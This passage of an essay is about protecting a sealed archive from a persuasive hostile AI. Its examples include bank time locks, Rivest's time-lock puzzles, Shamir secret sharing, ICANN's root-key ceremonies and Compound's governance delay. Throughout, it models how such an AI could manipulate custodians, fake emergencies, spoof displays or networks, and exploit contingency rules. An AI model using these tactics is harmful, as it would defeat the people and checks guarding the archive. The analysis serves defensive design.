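Bankers were slow to accept a lock that, in Invention & Technology's phrase, "barred friend as well as foe". If the clock stopped during the night, the bolts would stay shut in the morning. Makers therefore fitted two clock movements, and later three or four, so that the door would still open if one stopped. They also charged about $10 for a yearly inspection and another $5 for insurance against the costs of a lockout.

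Suppose each movement stops once in a thousand nights. With one movement, the bank is locked out about every three years. With two that fail independently, both stop on the same night once in a million nights, or about once in 2,700 years. A third adds almost no further protection against lockouts, and *A brief history of the time lock industry* suggests that makers sold the largest locks partly because a small one looked wrong on a massive door. Each extra movement also slightly raises the chance that the door opens early, because it opens as soon as the fastest clock runs down.

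According to the same history, nobody has ever documented a lockout with a properly maintained mechanical lock that had two or more movements. The claim comes from an enthusiast and doesn't cover neglected locks, which an archive would probably have after a disaster. Electronic time locks did worse when makers first tried them in the 1970s, because batteries and other parts failed and locked people out.

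A bank's time lock also binds people only briefly. Holbrook's ran for at most 72 hours, enough for a long weekend, and then somebody had to wind it again. A custodian whom an AI has persuaded can wait until the lock opens on Monday and then leave it unwound.

### A fixed date or a delay on request?

The bank's clock opens the door at an hour that somebody fixed in advance, and no request made during the night can change it. An archive could do the same over a longer period and open on, say, 1 January 2040. Until then, custodians have no decision for a persuader to influence. But people who need the archive in 2035 can't have it, and the lock gives no protection from 2040 onwards, so Gruetzemacher's dormant AI, hidden in consumer devices, could wait for that date.

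A delay that starts on request lets custodians open an archive in any year. If the vault opens thirty days after a custodian asks, people who need the archive in 2035 wait only thirty days. But a custodian again has to decide whether to ask, and an AI can try to influence that decision.

#### What thirty days are worth

The simplest benefit of a thirty-day delay is that the custodian can rest before deciding, unlike Raz's Ann, who is tired and must decide by midnight. He can also talk to his colleagues in person and send somebody to check the persuader's claims, so an adversary who relies on a lie has to sustain it under scrutiny for a month.

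Some of the persuasion would also wear off, but probably not most of it. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, most of the AI's effect on opinion had gone when they measured it again five to ten months later. If the effect shrank by the same proportion every month, between 68% (if the fall took about five months) and 83% (if it took about ten) would remain after thirty days. The effect may fade faster at first, but founders who are counting on custodians to cool off should still allow several months.

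All of this assumes that the persuader stops talking. Suppose a deceived custodian has started the thirty-day clock and can withdraw his request on any day. If he has a 10% chance each day of seeing through the deception, his request has a 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, chance of surviving all thirty days. If the AI keeps working on him and lowers that daily chance to 1%, his request survives 74% of the time. A charter that imposes a delay should therefore also cut the custodian off from whoever asked him to make the request, and have colleagues who never heard the argument check it.

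#### A request that never ends

A patient adversary could also get round a delay by suggesting, as a precaution, that custodians keep a request running at all times so that they can open the vault quickly in an emergency. Custodians who agreed would remove the delay without breaking any rule. Founders can prevent this by making each request lapse if unused within a day of the delay ending, and by forbidding a new request until the old one has lapsed. With a 30-day delay, even custodians who made requests continuously could then open the vault on only one day in 31.

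Delays help an adversary that wants the archive kept shut. Each request to open it must wait a month, without any effort from the adversary. If any custodian can cancel a request, the adversary needs to alarm only one of them each month to keep the archive shut. A delay can also hold up an urgent repair.

### Locking a file with arithmetic

Much of an archive is information, which founders can encrypt instead of putting behind a door. A cryptographic time lock would then have to stop everyone from reading it before a set time, even people who have the file and all the custodians' keys.

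Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996), in *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, first considered an obvious method in which the founder encrypts the file with a short key, throws the key away and lets people find it by trying every possibility. This works badly because a thousand computers can share the guessing and finish a thousand times sooner, and anyone might guess the key on the first day.

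They needed a task that many computers can't share, and chose repeated squaring. Their method works like this:

1. The founder picks two large secret prime numbers, p and q, and multiplies them to get n.
2. She estimates how many squarings a solver can do per second, S, and multiplies this by the number of seconds she wants the file to stay locked, T. The result, t = T × S, is the number of squarings the puzzle will require.
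3. She encrypts the file with an ordinary random key, K, which is far too long to guess.
4. She picks a starting number, a, and works out b, the result of squaring it t times and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. In symbols, b = a^(2^t) mod n.
5. She adds b to K, again keeping only the remainder. She publishes this sum with n, a, t and the encrypted file, then erases p, q and everything else.

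A solver has to square a, t times over, to get b. Subtracting b from the published sum gives K, which opens the file.

A small example shows why extra computers don't help. Let n = 7 × 11 = 77, a = 2 and t = 10. Repeated squaring gives 4, 16, 25 (the remainder when 256 is divided by 77), then 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so b is 16. Each number depends on the one before, so a second computer can't start the next step until the first has finished. Rivest and colleagues say they know of no obvious shortcut for somebody who knows only n, but they don't prove that none exists.

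Anyone who knows the factors of n can take a shortcut. The founder multiplies (7 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 60. She then divides 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, by 60 and gets a remainder of 4. So b = 2⁴ = 16, and she can skip the ten squarings. This lets her quickly make a puzzle that takes others years to solve. If the puzzle has a 2,048-bit n and requires 80 trillion squarings, the shortcut takes about two thousand, which a computer of 1999 could do in roughly a second.

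Once the puzzle's factors, p and q, are erased, it binds custodians more tightly than any rule, oath or quorum, because they couldn't open the file early even if they and the founder all agreed to. But outsiders can't verify that the founder erased the factors, or that her computer didn't keep a copy. If she did keep them, an AI would only have to persuade her. The puzzle also protects only the file's secrecy, so a persuaded custodian could still destroy it.

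A time-lock puzzle also doesn't open on a set date. Somebody has to run a computer continuously until it is solved, and if they start five years late, they finish about five years late. Rivest and colleagues thought the method best for waits of less than a month. Anyone with a copy of the puzzle can start solving it without telling the custodians. An AI that copied it on the day the founders sealed the archive would start years before honest people who turned to it only after a disaster, so the puzzle has to stay offline too.

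### The 35-year puzzle

In 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th birthday with a time capsule meant to stay shut for another 35. Rivest made a puzzle, LCS35, whose solution would be the signal to open it. He explained how he set its length in a talk transcribed as *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*. He estimated that a computer could do 3,000 squarings a second. Following the semiconductor industry's forecasts, he assumed that speeds would grow by 22% a year until 2012 and 7.5% a year after that. Over 35 years, that came to about 80 trillion squarings.

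Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, finished the LCS35 puzzle's squarings on 15 April 2019, after three years and three months of computing (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). He used an Intel processor of the kind found in home computers. While he was finishing, a team called Cryptophage was running a faster squaring method on an FPGA, a chip that engineers can rewire for a single task. MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle* reported that the team was on track to need only two months, and it finished on 10 May.

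| Machine | Squarings per second | Time for 80 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Rivest's estimate for 1999 | 3,000 | about 840 years |
| Fabrot's processor | about 780,000 | 3.25 years |
| Cryptophage's chip | about 15 million | 2 months |

Rivest's growth rates imply about 60,000 squarings a second for the years when Fabrot was working. Fabrot's machine was about 13 times faster than that, and Cryptophage's was more than 200 times faster. Both solvers did every squaring, so neither broke the mathematics. Rivest told MIT CSAIL that the resources needed for one squaring had fallen by much more than he predicted.

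The capsule stayed shut for twenty years partly because hardly anyone was trying to open it. Fabrot must have started around the beginning of 2016, and Rivest said he had no idea that anyone was working on the problem. A puzzle gives its custodians no sign that someone is solving it, unlike a vault, where they can hear drilling.

#### The slowest solver is the one in need

*Scalable Time-Lock Puzzles* (Abadi, Grigor and colleagues, 2023) points out that whoever sets a puzzle has to assume the most powerful solver in the world, so everybody else waits longer. For an archive, this favours an adversary with fast hardware over the survivors. If founders in 2019 had set a puzzle to delay an adversary with Cryptophage's chip for thirty days, survivors with a computer like Fabrot's would have needed about nineteen months to solve it. Survivors who trusted only simple old machines, which are easier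 to check for tampering, would have needed more than 400 years at Rivest's 3,000 squarings a second.

A hostile AI would probably have better chips than the survivors and might design faster ones. Founders could make the puzzle shorter, but then it would barely slow the AI down. Abadi and colleagues address the gap in computing power by letting people with weak computers pay helpers with strong ones, and withholding payment if the solution comes late. After an AI disaster, it may be unsafe to hire the helpers with the fastest machines.

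Rivest set a new puzzle in 2019. It needs 2⁵⁶ squarings, about 900 times as many as LCS35, and its modulus, n, is 50% longer. MIT expects it to last at least fifteen years. At the speed of Cryptophage's chip it would take about 150 years, so solving it by 2034 will take hardware that averages ten times that speed. ScienceBlogs' *Ron Rivest publishes new time lock puzzle* (2019) quotes the rules, under which the laboratory's director will open the capsule at a celebration in 2034 if no solution has arrived by September 2033. If there is no director by then, MIT's president will name somebody else to do it.

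That is sensible for a box of souvenirs, and it keeps the capsule from staying shut forever if the forecast errs in the other direction. It also means the puzzle never really locked the capsule, because the director could have opened it at any time and only a promise prevented it. An archive's founders could copy the fixed date, but a persuader might then ignore the puzzle and approach the director's equivalent.

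### Asking people to keep the time

Rivest and colleagues also described a timed release that requires no forecast of computer speeds. It relies on several independent agents, each of whom publishes a new secret number every hour. Suppose a founder wants to lock a key until noon on 1 January 2040. She splits the key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. She then asks each of seven agents to encrypt one share with the number that the agent will publish at that hour, and she keeps the encrypted shares. Once the agents publish those numbers, anyone who has the encrypted shares can rebuild the key.

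The agents store nothing for her and never see what the key opens. Each number reveals all of that agent's earlier ones, so survivors who miss the number for 2040 can use the one for 2045. Nobody has to run a computer for decades, and the lock is accurate to the hour. Any five of the seven agents are enough, so the lock still works if one or two die or disappear.

In *ETHTID*, Stengele, Raiber and colleagues (2021) built something similar on Ethereum, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. A council creates a key, each member holds only a share of it, and the members publish their shares at a set time. They pay deposits, which they can lose if they misbehave. Stengele and colleagues want nobody to get the key early and everybody to get it in the end, but they say both depend entirely on how the council behaves. They also can't stop members from communicating privately, so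 enough members could combine their shares a year early without leaving a trace on the ledger.

A council avoids the risk that a puzzle will fail because the founders misjudged future computers, but it depends on their having judged people correctly. When the threat is a persuasive AI, a council also brings back the danger of custodians being persuaded, which the time lock was meant to remove. The deposits help only a little because, like fines, they can't outweigh the harm that a persuaded member believes he is preventing.

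Rivest's agents should be somewhat harder to persuade than an archive's own custodians. Everyone who has locked anything until a given hour relies on the same number, so an agent who published it early to help with a flood would also expose strangers' diaries and sealed bids. That gives the agent a reason to refuse that doesn't depend on the merits of the case. An agent could still pass the number on privately, and Rivest and colleagues worry that some might sell theirs.

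They also suggest building the agents into small tamper-proof devices, since the job is so simple. Such a device can't be persuaded, but people have to make it and keep it powered and connected for as long as the archive needs it. It also needs the correct date. If it gets the date from a network, an AI that controls the network could send it a false date, such as 2040, before that year arrives.

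Founders could use both methods, so that opening the file requires solving the puzzle and having the agents' numbers. An adversary would then have to beat both to get in early. But survivors would be shut out if either method failed, and a disaster that destroyed the computer networks could easily keep the agents from releasing their numbers.

### Quantum computers and the factors of n

The fast chips of 2019 shortened the wait for LCS35, but a machine that could factor n would eliminate it, because knowing p and q lets the solver take the founder's shortcut. Ordinary computers can't factor numbers this large in any reasonable time. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could, if someone built one large and reliable enough.

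Estimates of how large a quantum computer would have to be to factor a 2,048-bit number like the one in LCS35 have fallen quickly. In 2019, researchers estimated that it would need 20 million qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring* reduced this to a million in May 2025. In February 2026, *The Pinnacle Architecture* went below 100,000 by using more efficient error correction. The start-up Oratomic then made headlines with an estimate of 10,000 for a machine built from single atoms. Andersen and Greplova (2026) explain in *Expert commentary* that atoms are about a thousand times slower than chips, and that the calculation would take a century with so few of them. In October 2026, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, by Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, gave a figure for cat qubits, a type of superconducting circuit that suppresses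 one of the two main kinds of error.

| Machine assumed | Qubits | Time to factor a 2,048-bit number |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 million | 1 week |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | under 100,000 | about 1 month |
| Oratomic's atoms | 10,000 | about 100 years |
| Cat qubits, almost no bit-flips | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Cat qubits, a bit-flip about every hour | about 45,000 | at least 3.14 days |

None of these machines exists. The figure of 22,593 assumes that a qubit goes about a hundred years without a bit-flip, an error that turns a 0 into a 1. The same company's best reported time is 44 minutes, according to UA.News' *Researchers estimate RSA-2048 could be cracked in 3 days*. That is fairly close to the one hour assumed in the last row, but the company measured it for a single qubit, and a working machine would need tens of thousands running together. UA.News adds that the largest array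 of qubits so far has 6,100 atoms and isn't a usable computer for this purpose, and that nobody has yet peer-reviewed the study.

A puzzle made in 2026 that runs for a month is safe from quantum computers for now, but a twenty-year seal may not be. Between 2019 and 2026, the lowest estimate of the size of machine needed fell nearly a thousandfold, excluding designs that would take a century to run. Founders who relied on factoring staying hard until 2046 would be making a forecast much like the one Rivest got wrong. An adversary could also copy the puzzle today and keep it until a large enough machine exists. AI may shorten that wait. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (2026) used language models to search for more efficient quantum circuits, and reports needing fewer than a billion of the most resource-intensive operations, compared with 2.7 billion in an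 influential earlier design.

A founder can avoid the problem by choosing a puzzle without factors. Rivest mentions one that repeatedly applies a hash function, a scrambling operation that nobody knows how to reverse. Factoring doesn't help solve it, but the founder has no shortcut either and must do all the work herself. She can save time by running many short chains of hashes at once on different computers and using the end of each chain to lock the start of the next. The solver would still have to finish each chain before starting the next. Such a puzzle would keep all the other weaknesses, including the long wait for survivors with slow machines.

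The council on Ethereum is also exposed, because it uses elliptic-curve keys. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that about 30,000 cat qubits could break Bitcoin's elliptic-curve keys in an hour, and a machine that did the same to the council's key would let an adversary read everything without approaching any member. Splitting a key into shares doesn't have this weakness if founders hand out the shares on paper. With a threshold of five, four shares reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power an adversary has, so the adversary would have to get a fifth from someone who holds one.

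## What happens when a shared procedure meets a crisis?

An adversary who has four shares of a key and needs five must still persuade one more custodian. But a rule that requires several custodians can fail when they all believe the same lie or can't reach the vault. In 2020, the people who manage the internet's root signing key faced a jammed safe and a travel ban, and they left detailed public records of their response.

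### Splitting a secret

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard way to split a key. It relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines pass through a single point. Suppose a founder wants any two custodians to be able to rebuild a secret number. She draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each custodian a different point on it. Any two can redraw the line and see where it crosses the axis, but one alone can't.

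For a quorum of three, she uses a parabola, because three points are enough to determine it. Say the secret is 4 and she picks the curve y = x² + 2x + 4. She gives the first custodian the curve's height at x = 1, the second its height at x = 2, and so on up to the seventh. The seven shares are 7, 12, 19, 28, 39, 52 and 67. If the first three custodians meet, their numbers rise by 5 and then by 7. On a parabola the rise changes by the same amount at each step, here 2, so the rise from x = 0 to x = 1 must be 3. The height at x = 0, which is the secret, is therefore 7 − 3 = 4. Any other three custodians can get the same answer with a little more algebra.

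Two custodians who have only 7 and 12 can't tell how fast the curve steepens, so it could cross the axis almost anywhere. In practice the founder chooses the curve at random and keeps only the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so two shares don't rule out any possible key.

The method has two weaknesses that matter for an archive. First, a persuaded custodian can spoil the result by lying about his share. If the third reports 20 instead of 19, the three of them get 5 and can't tell from the arithmetic who lied. Founders can prevent this by signing each share so that colleagues can check it. Second, when custodians enter their shares into a computer to rebuild the key, whoever controls that computer gets the whole key and needs nobody's consent the next time.

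### Three custodians out of seven

Suppose an adversary approaches all seven custodians and has the same chance, p, of persuading each one, independently of the others. With a quorum of three, it gets the archive opened if it persuades three or more. The chance of this is

1 − (1 − p)⁷ − 7p(1 − p)⁶ − 21p²(1 − p)⁵,

where the subtracted terms are the chances that it persuades nobody, exactly one custodian and exactly two. At p = 10% those three terms are 0.478, 0.372 and 0.124, which leaves about 2.6%. To keep the archive shut, the adversary has to persuade at least five of the seven.

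| Chance of persuading each custodian | Archive opened (3 or more give in) | Archive kept shut (5 or more give in) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 24% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 77% | 23% |

If the adversary has a 10% chance of persuading each keeper, a quorum of three out of seven is about four times as safe as a single keeper. At 50%, the quorum is much less safe than a single keeper, because the adversary has seven people to try and needs only three. The two arrangements are equally safe at about 26%. In the experiment by Wachowiak and colleagues, a hostile AI steered people to the decision it wanted about 30% of the time, even when a second AI was warning them. At that rate, the adversary would persuade a quorum 35% of the time, so a single keeper would be slightly safer.

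### When every custodian sees the same thing

These figures again assume that custodians decide independently. Suppose instead that there is a 5% chance that the AI finds an argument that persuades everybody who hears it, and that otherwise each custodian has the usual 10% chance of giving in. The AI then persuades a quorum of three 7.4% of the time instead of 2.6%. Raising the quorum to five lowers this to 5.0%, and even requiring all seven custodians can't lower it below 5%.

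A false display can have the same effect without any argument. In February 2025 thieves emptied a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which required several people to approve a transfer out of it. The thieves had tampered with the web page where the signers reviewed transfers. The page showed a routine payment, but the instruction the signers approved gave the thieves control of the wallet. Extra signers looking at the same page would not have helped, but one who read the instruction on separate equipment might have noticed the switch.

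Custodians need separate sources of information as well as separate keys. They would also have to avoid all relying on the same make of computer or AI assistant to interpret what they found.

### How the internet's root key is guarded

When somebody types a web address, a server called a resolver looks up the matching machine in the domain name system (DNS). A forged answer could send that person to an impostor's site. Since 2010, resolvers have been able to check answers using a chain of digital signatures that starts from one key, the root key signing key (KSK). ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, looks after this key through IANA, a unit run by its affiliate PTI.

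About four times a year, a group meets to use the key in what IANA calls a ceremony. Its work is dull. It signs the lesser keys that will protect the root of the system for the next three months. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Management in 2020*, sets out the design, which he oversaw as head of IANA, and other participants have filled in details:

1. Copies of the key sit inside tamper-resistant signing devices at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. Visitors pass fingerprint and retinal scanners, according to The Register's *Internet root keymasters must think they're cursed*.
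2. Each site has two safes. One contains the signing devices and a laptop, and the other contains deposit boxes with the smart cards that activate the devices. A volunteer's account, APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), explains that a different person controls access to each element.
3. Fourteen volunteers from outside ICANN hold keys to the boxes. Each box needs two keys at once, the volunteer's and one that the staff member running the ceremony holds, as Eklund-Löwinder (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, describes. Any three of a site's seven cards can activate a signing device.
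4. Everyone follows a published script, step by step, while outside witnesses watch and cameras stream the event to the public. Anyone with a concern can interrupt. If something departs from the script, the participants record it as an exception.

The smart cards never leave the building, so three persuaded volunteers could do nothing from home. They would have to come in and, with staff present and an audience watching, ask for something that isn't in the script. The key also stays inside the signing devices, which avoids the weakness of rebuilding it on a computer. An archive could copy nearly all of these arrangements.

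One of the design's aims is a poor fit for an archive that holds secrets, though. Davies explains that it mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it knows about a break-in. Founders of an archive can't replace a secret design after an adversary has read it, but detecting tampering is very useful if a clean copy survives elsewhere.

### 2017: a warning two weeks before the change

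Every resolver that checks signatures has a copy of the root key's public half. If ICANN starts signing with a new key, a resolver that has only the old one stops working, and its users lose access to most of the internet. ICANN planned the first such change for 11 October 2017. *Root KSK rollover postponed*, by SIDN, the company that runs the Dutch .nl domain, estimated that 750 million people used resolvers that check signatures.

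For years, nobody could tell which keys those resolvers had. In late 2015 an engineer began designing a way for them to report it, and the standard came out in April 2017. In CircleID's *A closer look at postponing of root zone KSK rollover decision* (2017), the same engineer recalls thinking that this was probably too late to affect the October change. But in September about 12,000 addresses sent reports, and according to ICANN (2017) about 5% had only the old key. On 27 September ICANN postponed the change, explaining that it still had confidence in the old key and there was "no operational pressure to proceed". The next day, in *Root KSK roll delayed*, Larson (2017) told operators that some of them might believe they were ready because they had switched on automatic updates, when the updates had failed.

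The evidence for postponing was thin. Arends noted in *KSK Rollover Delay* that by late October only 0.57% of 4.2 million addresses had sent any report. ICANN removed some false alarms from the September reports and tried to contact the operators of the 500 suspect addresses that remained. When it postponed the change a second time, ICANN said it had heard back about only a fifth of them, and that most of those belonged to systems such as home routers and temporary virtual machines, which are almost impossible to trace. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, call the reports "noisy". Some listed keys that had never been used in the root, and others contained contradictions.

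ICANN also had no agreed threshold for calling off a change beforehand. Its advisers had recommended reversing a change if at least 0.5% of internet users were suffering from it after 72 hours. According to ICANN's *Update on the Root KSK Roll Project*, the official plan promised only to consider a reversal if "a considerable amount" of users were suffering. Both standards applied only after a change had been made. When ICANN postponed the second time, it asked the public to help choose criteria and promised at least three months' notice of the new date.

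The change went through in October 2018 with only a few disruptions. Perhaps it would have gone well a year earlier too, but the delay gave engineers time to find software whose developers had left out the new key, and it did ICANN very little harm. An archive's custodians couldn't count on a delay being so harmless. The episode also suggests that somebody could easily cause one. The reports that led ICANN to postpone the change came from just 620 addresses, most of which it could never trace. There is no sign that anybody faked them, but an adversary that wanted to keep an archive shut might need only a few hundred plausible warnings, sent too late for anyone to check.

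### February 2020: the safe that would not open

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, workers came to replace the two safes' locks, which the manufacturer no longer supported. One safe wouldn't open. Its lock indicated that the combination was right, but the bolt didn't move.

Davies lists what went through people's minds. They wondered whether the person responsible for the safe had forgotten the combination or misdialed it. These locks make users wait longer after each failure, so guessing could cause long delays. Nobody could see inside to find which part had broken, and both the lock and the safe were designed to resist being forced open. The volunteers also had flights home, and if fewer than three could stay, the group would have to meet again at an unknown date.

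They called a locksmith. The manufacturer's instructions for this kind of failure were to drill, which APNIC reports people expected to take a few hours. It took about 20 hours over two days, partly because the drilling set off defences in the lock. Three volunteers managed to stay, and the ceremony went ahead on the evening of Saturday 15 February with a few optional steps left out. Its main purpose was to sign keys for April to June, so it still took place more than six weeks before that period began.

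This was an honest repair, and the staff handled it openly. But one man with the right tools and instructions got through the safe in two working days. A determined intruder could have done the same, though not quickly or without leaving obvious damage. The damage may be enough for an archive that needs only to detect tampering. To keep designs secret, custodians would have to rely on guards arriving within those 20 hours.

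A custodian who wanted the vault drilled could also fake a broken lock by entering the wrong combination and claiming that the lock had jammed. The staff couldn't tell at first whether a person or the mechanism had failed. In this case, such a trick would have been hard to hide because the volunteers and other witnesses were already on their way. The maintenance had been a quieter event that volunteers could attend if they were free, and Davies says IANA afterwards made such events more transparent.

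### April 2020: volunteers who could not travel

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April, but by March countries were closing their borders because of the pandemic. IANA's design allowed a ceremony to go ahead without the minimum number of volunteers after a disaster, but Davies concedes that nobody had properly defined what would count as a disaster.

IANA therefore had to work out its choices during the crisis. In March it posted three options to a public mailing list for DNS engineers, which Eklund-Löwinder quotes. The first was to go ahead as planned with volunteers from around the world. If that proved impossible, IANA would pick another date and use only volunteers based in the United States. The third was a ceremony with only staff present. IANA also had a longer list of options, ordered roughly from mild to severe, which included finding new volunteers who could travel and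 signing for more than three months at once. Staff also considered drilling open the volunteers' deposit boxes, as they had once done for two volunteers who had resigned. The most severe option was to remove the root's signatures altogether.

They chose the staff-only ceremony and moved it to El Segundo because the staff lived near Los Angeles. ICANN's board and executives approved the plan, and IANA revised the practice statement, the public document that sets the rules for the key. Four of the seven volunteers then sent their keys to four staff members. The Register reports that each volunteer wrapped a key in opaque material and sealed it in a tamper-evident bag. The bag had to stay closed until the ceremony so the volunteer could check it over the video stream. Volunteers watched and could interrupt through a private video call. The auditor, who would normally attend in person, also watched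 online.

The group signed nine months of keys instead of three, so that nobody would have to travel again before February 2021. Davies describes this as a balance between two risks, because signatures made far ahead must themselves be protected. IANA still released the signatures three months at a time, as usual.

Davies adds in *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity* that IANA postponed everything inessential, including replacing volunteers and installing a new signing device. An archive has even more reason to do this, because an adversary that has caused an emergency might well want to suggest new custodians.

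#### Who held the power that day?

In a normal ceremony, ICANN's staff control the building, the safes and one of the two keys to each box, but they can't use the root key unless three outsiders bring the other keys. On 23 April, under a change that ICANN's own board had approved, the staff had those keys too. Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or PTI, and they had access to four smart cards when three were enough.

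The volunteers did keep some control. Each had weeks to decide at home whether to post a key, and if five of the seven had refused, the staff would have had only two keys. That resembles a quorum voting in advance to hand over its power. Once the keys were posted, though, the volunteers could only object, and they had to judge what was happening from a video. They knew the staff and had no reason to expect a fake. Custodians watching a vault over a network that a hostile AI might control could be deceived like Bybit's signers or the Arup employee who paid out millions after a call with faked colleagues.

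If the volunteers had refused to send their keys, the staff could still have drilled the boxes to get the cards, although everyone would have known. The outsiders' keys were therefore a soft commitment for ICANN, which owned the building and could hire a locksmith. The staff kept to the rules mostly because the internet's engineers would stop trusting a root key that ICANN had used improperly. That deterrent may be weaker for an archive, because people who need it after a disaster may have no alternative to trust.

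The departure from normal procedure also lasted well over a year. IANA's public list, *Root KSK Ceremonies*, records another nine-month signing in February 2021 and a return to three months that October. In-person ceremonies didn't fully resume until 2022, according to Wessels and Arends. Staff were due to courier the four volunteers' keys back to them after the April ceremony, according to The Register, and nobody seems to have abused the arrangement. But an adversary that benefited from such an exception would have good reason to argue for extending it.

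### Did the 2026 key change go ahead?

ICANN had planned to change the root key every three years after 2018. The pandemic delayed the next change, and then the signing devices neared the end of their supported life. IANA generated a new key in 2023, abandoned it because it would have outlived the devices, and generated another in 2024. It scheduled the change to that key for 11 October 2026.

The change took place on that day. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, which runs Japan's .jp domain, relays ICANN's 15 October statement that the switch had finished as planned. ICANN had received reports that some systems were affected and was still assessing them. It plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) also reports the change and suggests that most people will not have noticed it.

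A resolver accepts a new root key only if the old key has signed it, and only after observing it for at least 30 days. Hackaday points out that a forger would have to keep control of the system for a month. The delay is a time lock that doesn't depend on anybody's judgement. ICANN had published the new key 21 months before the switch.

In July 2026, ICANN's *Preparing for the Root Zone KSK Rollover* (2026) reported that more than 95% of reporting resolvers had the new key, so up to 5% might not have had it. In 2017, a figure of about 5% had stopped the first key change. The two figures come from different groups of resolvers and aren't strictly comparable, but the engineers were less worried in 2026. They had been through this once and knew that the first change had eventually worked with a very similar pattern of adoption. Custodians who may open their archive once in a lifetime won't know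 which alarming numbers are normal unless they rehearse.

### What would an archive under attack lack?

ICANN handled its exceptions honestly partly because it was never in much of a hurry. It could wait a year in 2017. In 2020 it had more than six weeks to spare when the safe jammed and about ten weeks when travel stopped, because each ceremony signs for a period that hasn't begun yet. After a disaster, custodians may face people who need clean software the same day. Founders can make fewer requests urgent by handing out in advance whatever would be harmless in an adversary's hands, such as the printed waterworks manuals.

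Public notice would be harder to reproduce. On the eve of the April ceremony, Davies thanked the mailing list's members for their ideas for the plan, and anyone could read the script and watch the stream. This worked because the engineers could recognise each other and trust that they were all reading the same messages. If an AI controlled the networks, it could fill such a list with invented experts or show each custodian a different version. Paper notices read aloud at a meeting would be safer but reach far fewer people.

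IANA (2026) reports that sixteen consecutive annual outside audits of the root key, including the one for 2020, have found no exceptions. The latest covers the year to November 2025. (Exceptions are failures of control, not the recorded departures from a script.) But an audit finds a problem only afterwards. ICANN could then replace the key, while custodians who had released a design to the wrong party could only learn from the mistake. An archive would therefore need reviewers who act before the vault opens, and the adversary could try to persuade them too.

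A ranked list of options should survive an attack best, because founders can write it on paper years ahead. IANA had to draw up its list in weeks, and Davies suggests, as an improvement to consider, mapping out trigger conditions in advance for each contingency. He also remarks that spreading roles around the world to prevent collusion is "basically your worst enemy" in this kind of crisis. An archive faces a further danger because a hostile AI, unlike a virus, could exploit the rules. If it learned that two local custodians may act alone whenever the other five can't travel, it would know which roads and flights to disrupt and which two people to talk to.

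## Should the rules include an emergency exit?

An emergency exit is a provision that lets custodians bypass the ordinary rules in a crisis. If the charter allowed no exceptions, an adversary would gain nothing by closing the roads, but custodians might have to keep the archive shut in a disaster that nobody foresaw. An emergency exit would let a persuader get around the rules without arguing against them, by convincing custodians that the current situation qualifies as an emergency.

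Whether an exit is worth having depends partly on how common real and fake emergencies are. Suppose, as earlier, that a wrongful release does 100 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 10. Suppose also that custodians recognise 90% of real emergencies but believe 30% of fake ones. The exit then prevents 0.9 × 10 = 9 units of harm for each real emergency and causes 0.3 × 100 = 30 for each fake, so it does more good than harm only if real emergencies are more than 3.3 times as common as fakes. If a wrongful refusal would do 50 units of harm, the exit breaks even at two real emergencies for every three fakes. But adding the exit will also increase the number of fakes, because an adversary who wants the archive open has little reason to fake an emergency if the rules make no exception for one.

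Some organisations have tried both approaches with large sums at stake. Their members write the rules into programs on a blockchain, a shared public ledger such as Ethereum, and the programs carry them out without needing anyone's approval. Unlike a secret, the money these organisations guard can be returned after a theft.

### A repair that had to wait

Only holders of the COMP token can change the program that runs Compound, a lending service. According to OpenZeppelin's *Compound TUSD Integration Issue Retrospective*, a proposal waits two days before voting starts, voting lasts three days, and a successful proposal waits two more days before it takes effect. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* reports that Compound's developers wanted this process to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through.

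On 29 September 2021, an update to the DeFi protocol Compound took effect, which voters had approved by 729,781 votes to none. A mistake in it let some users claim far more COMP tokens than they had earned. Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments and that any change would take seven days. NewsBTC's *Compound Finance suffers bug* estimated that at most 280,000 tokens, worth over $80 million, could be wrongly paid out. Crypto News Australia's *DeFi Protocol Compound Finance Looks to Restore Confidence by Passing Repair Bug* reports that, while the repair was pending, somebody triggered a transfer of another $68.8 million into the faulty pool, raising that limit.

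The repair took effect on 8 October, nine days after the faulty update. By mid-October, according to Compound (2021), users had returned 163,000 tokens and left another 130,000 unclaimed, but about 200,000 were still missing. Those were worth about $60 million at the price Blockworks gives, around $300 each.

An exit that let someone stop the payments on the first day would probably have saved much of this. But the wait also prevented a second mistake. Within hours of the discovery, one member proposed a stopgap that would disable the rewards altogether. Voters backed it by a wide margin, but the member cancelled it on 6 October because it would have broken other companies' programs that relied on claiming COMP. With emergency powers, the member might have put it into effect on the first night.

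The wait did little for its original purpose, since a week of public review hadn't revealed the fault in the update. An archive's custodians shouldn't expect a delay to reveal a subtle error in a new compiler either, unless a competent person has time to test the compiler and somebody makes sure they do. OpenZeppelin also notes that anybody can read a proposed security fix during those seven days and use it to work out where the weakness is.

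### A majority that lasted a moment

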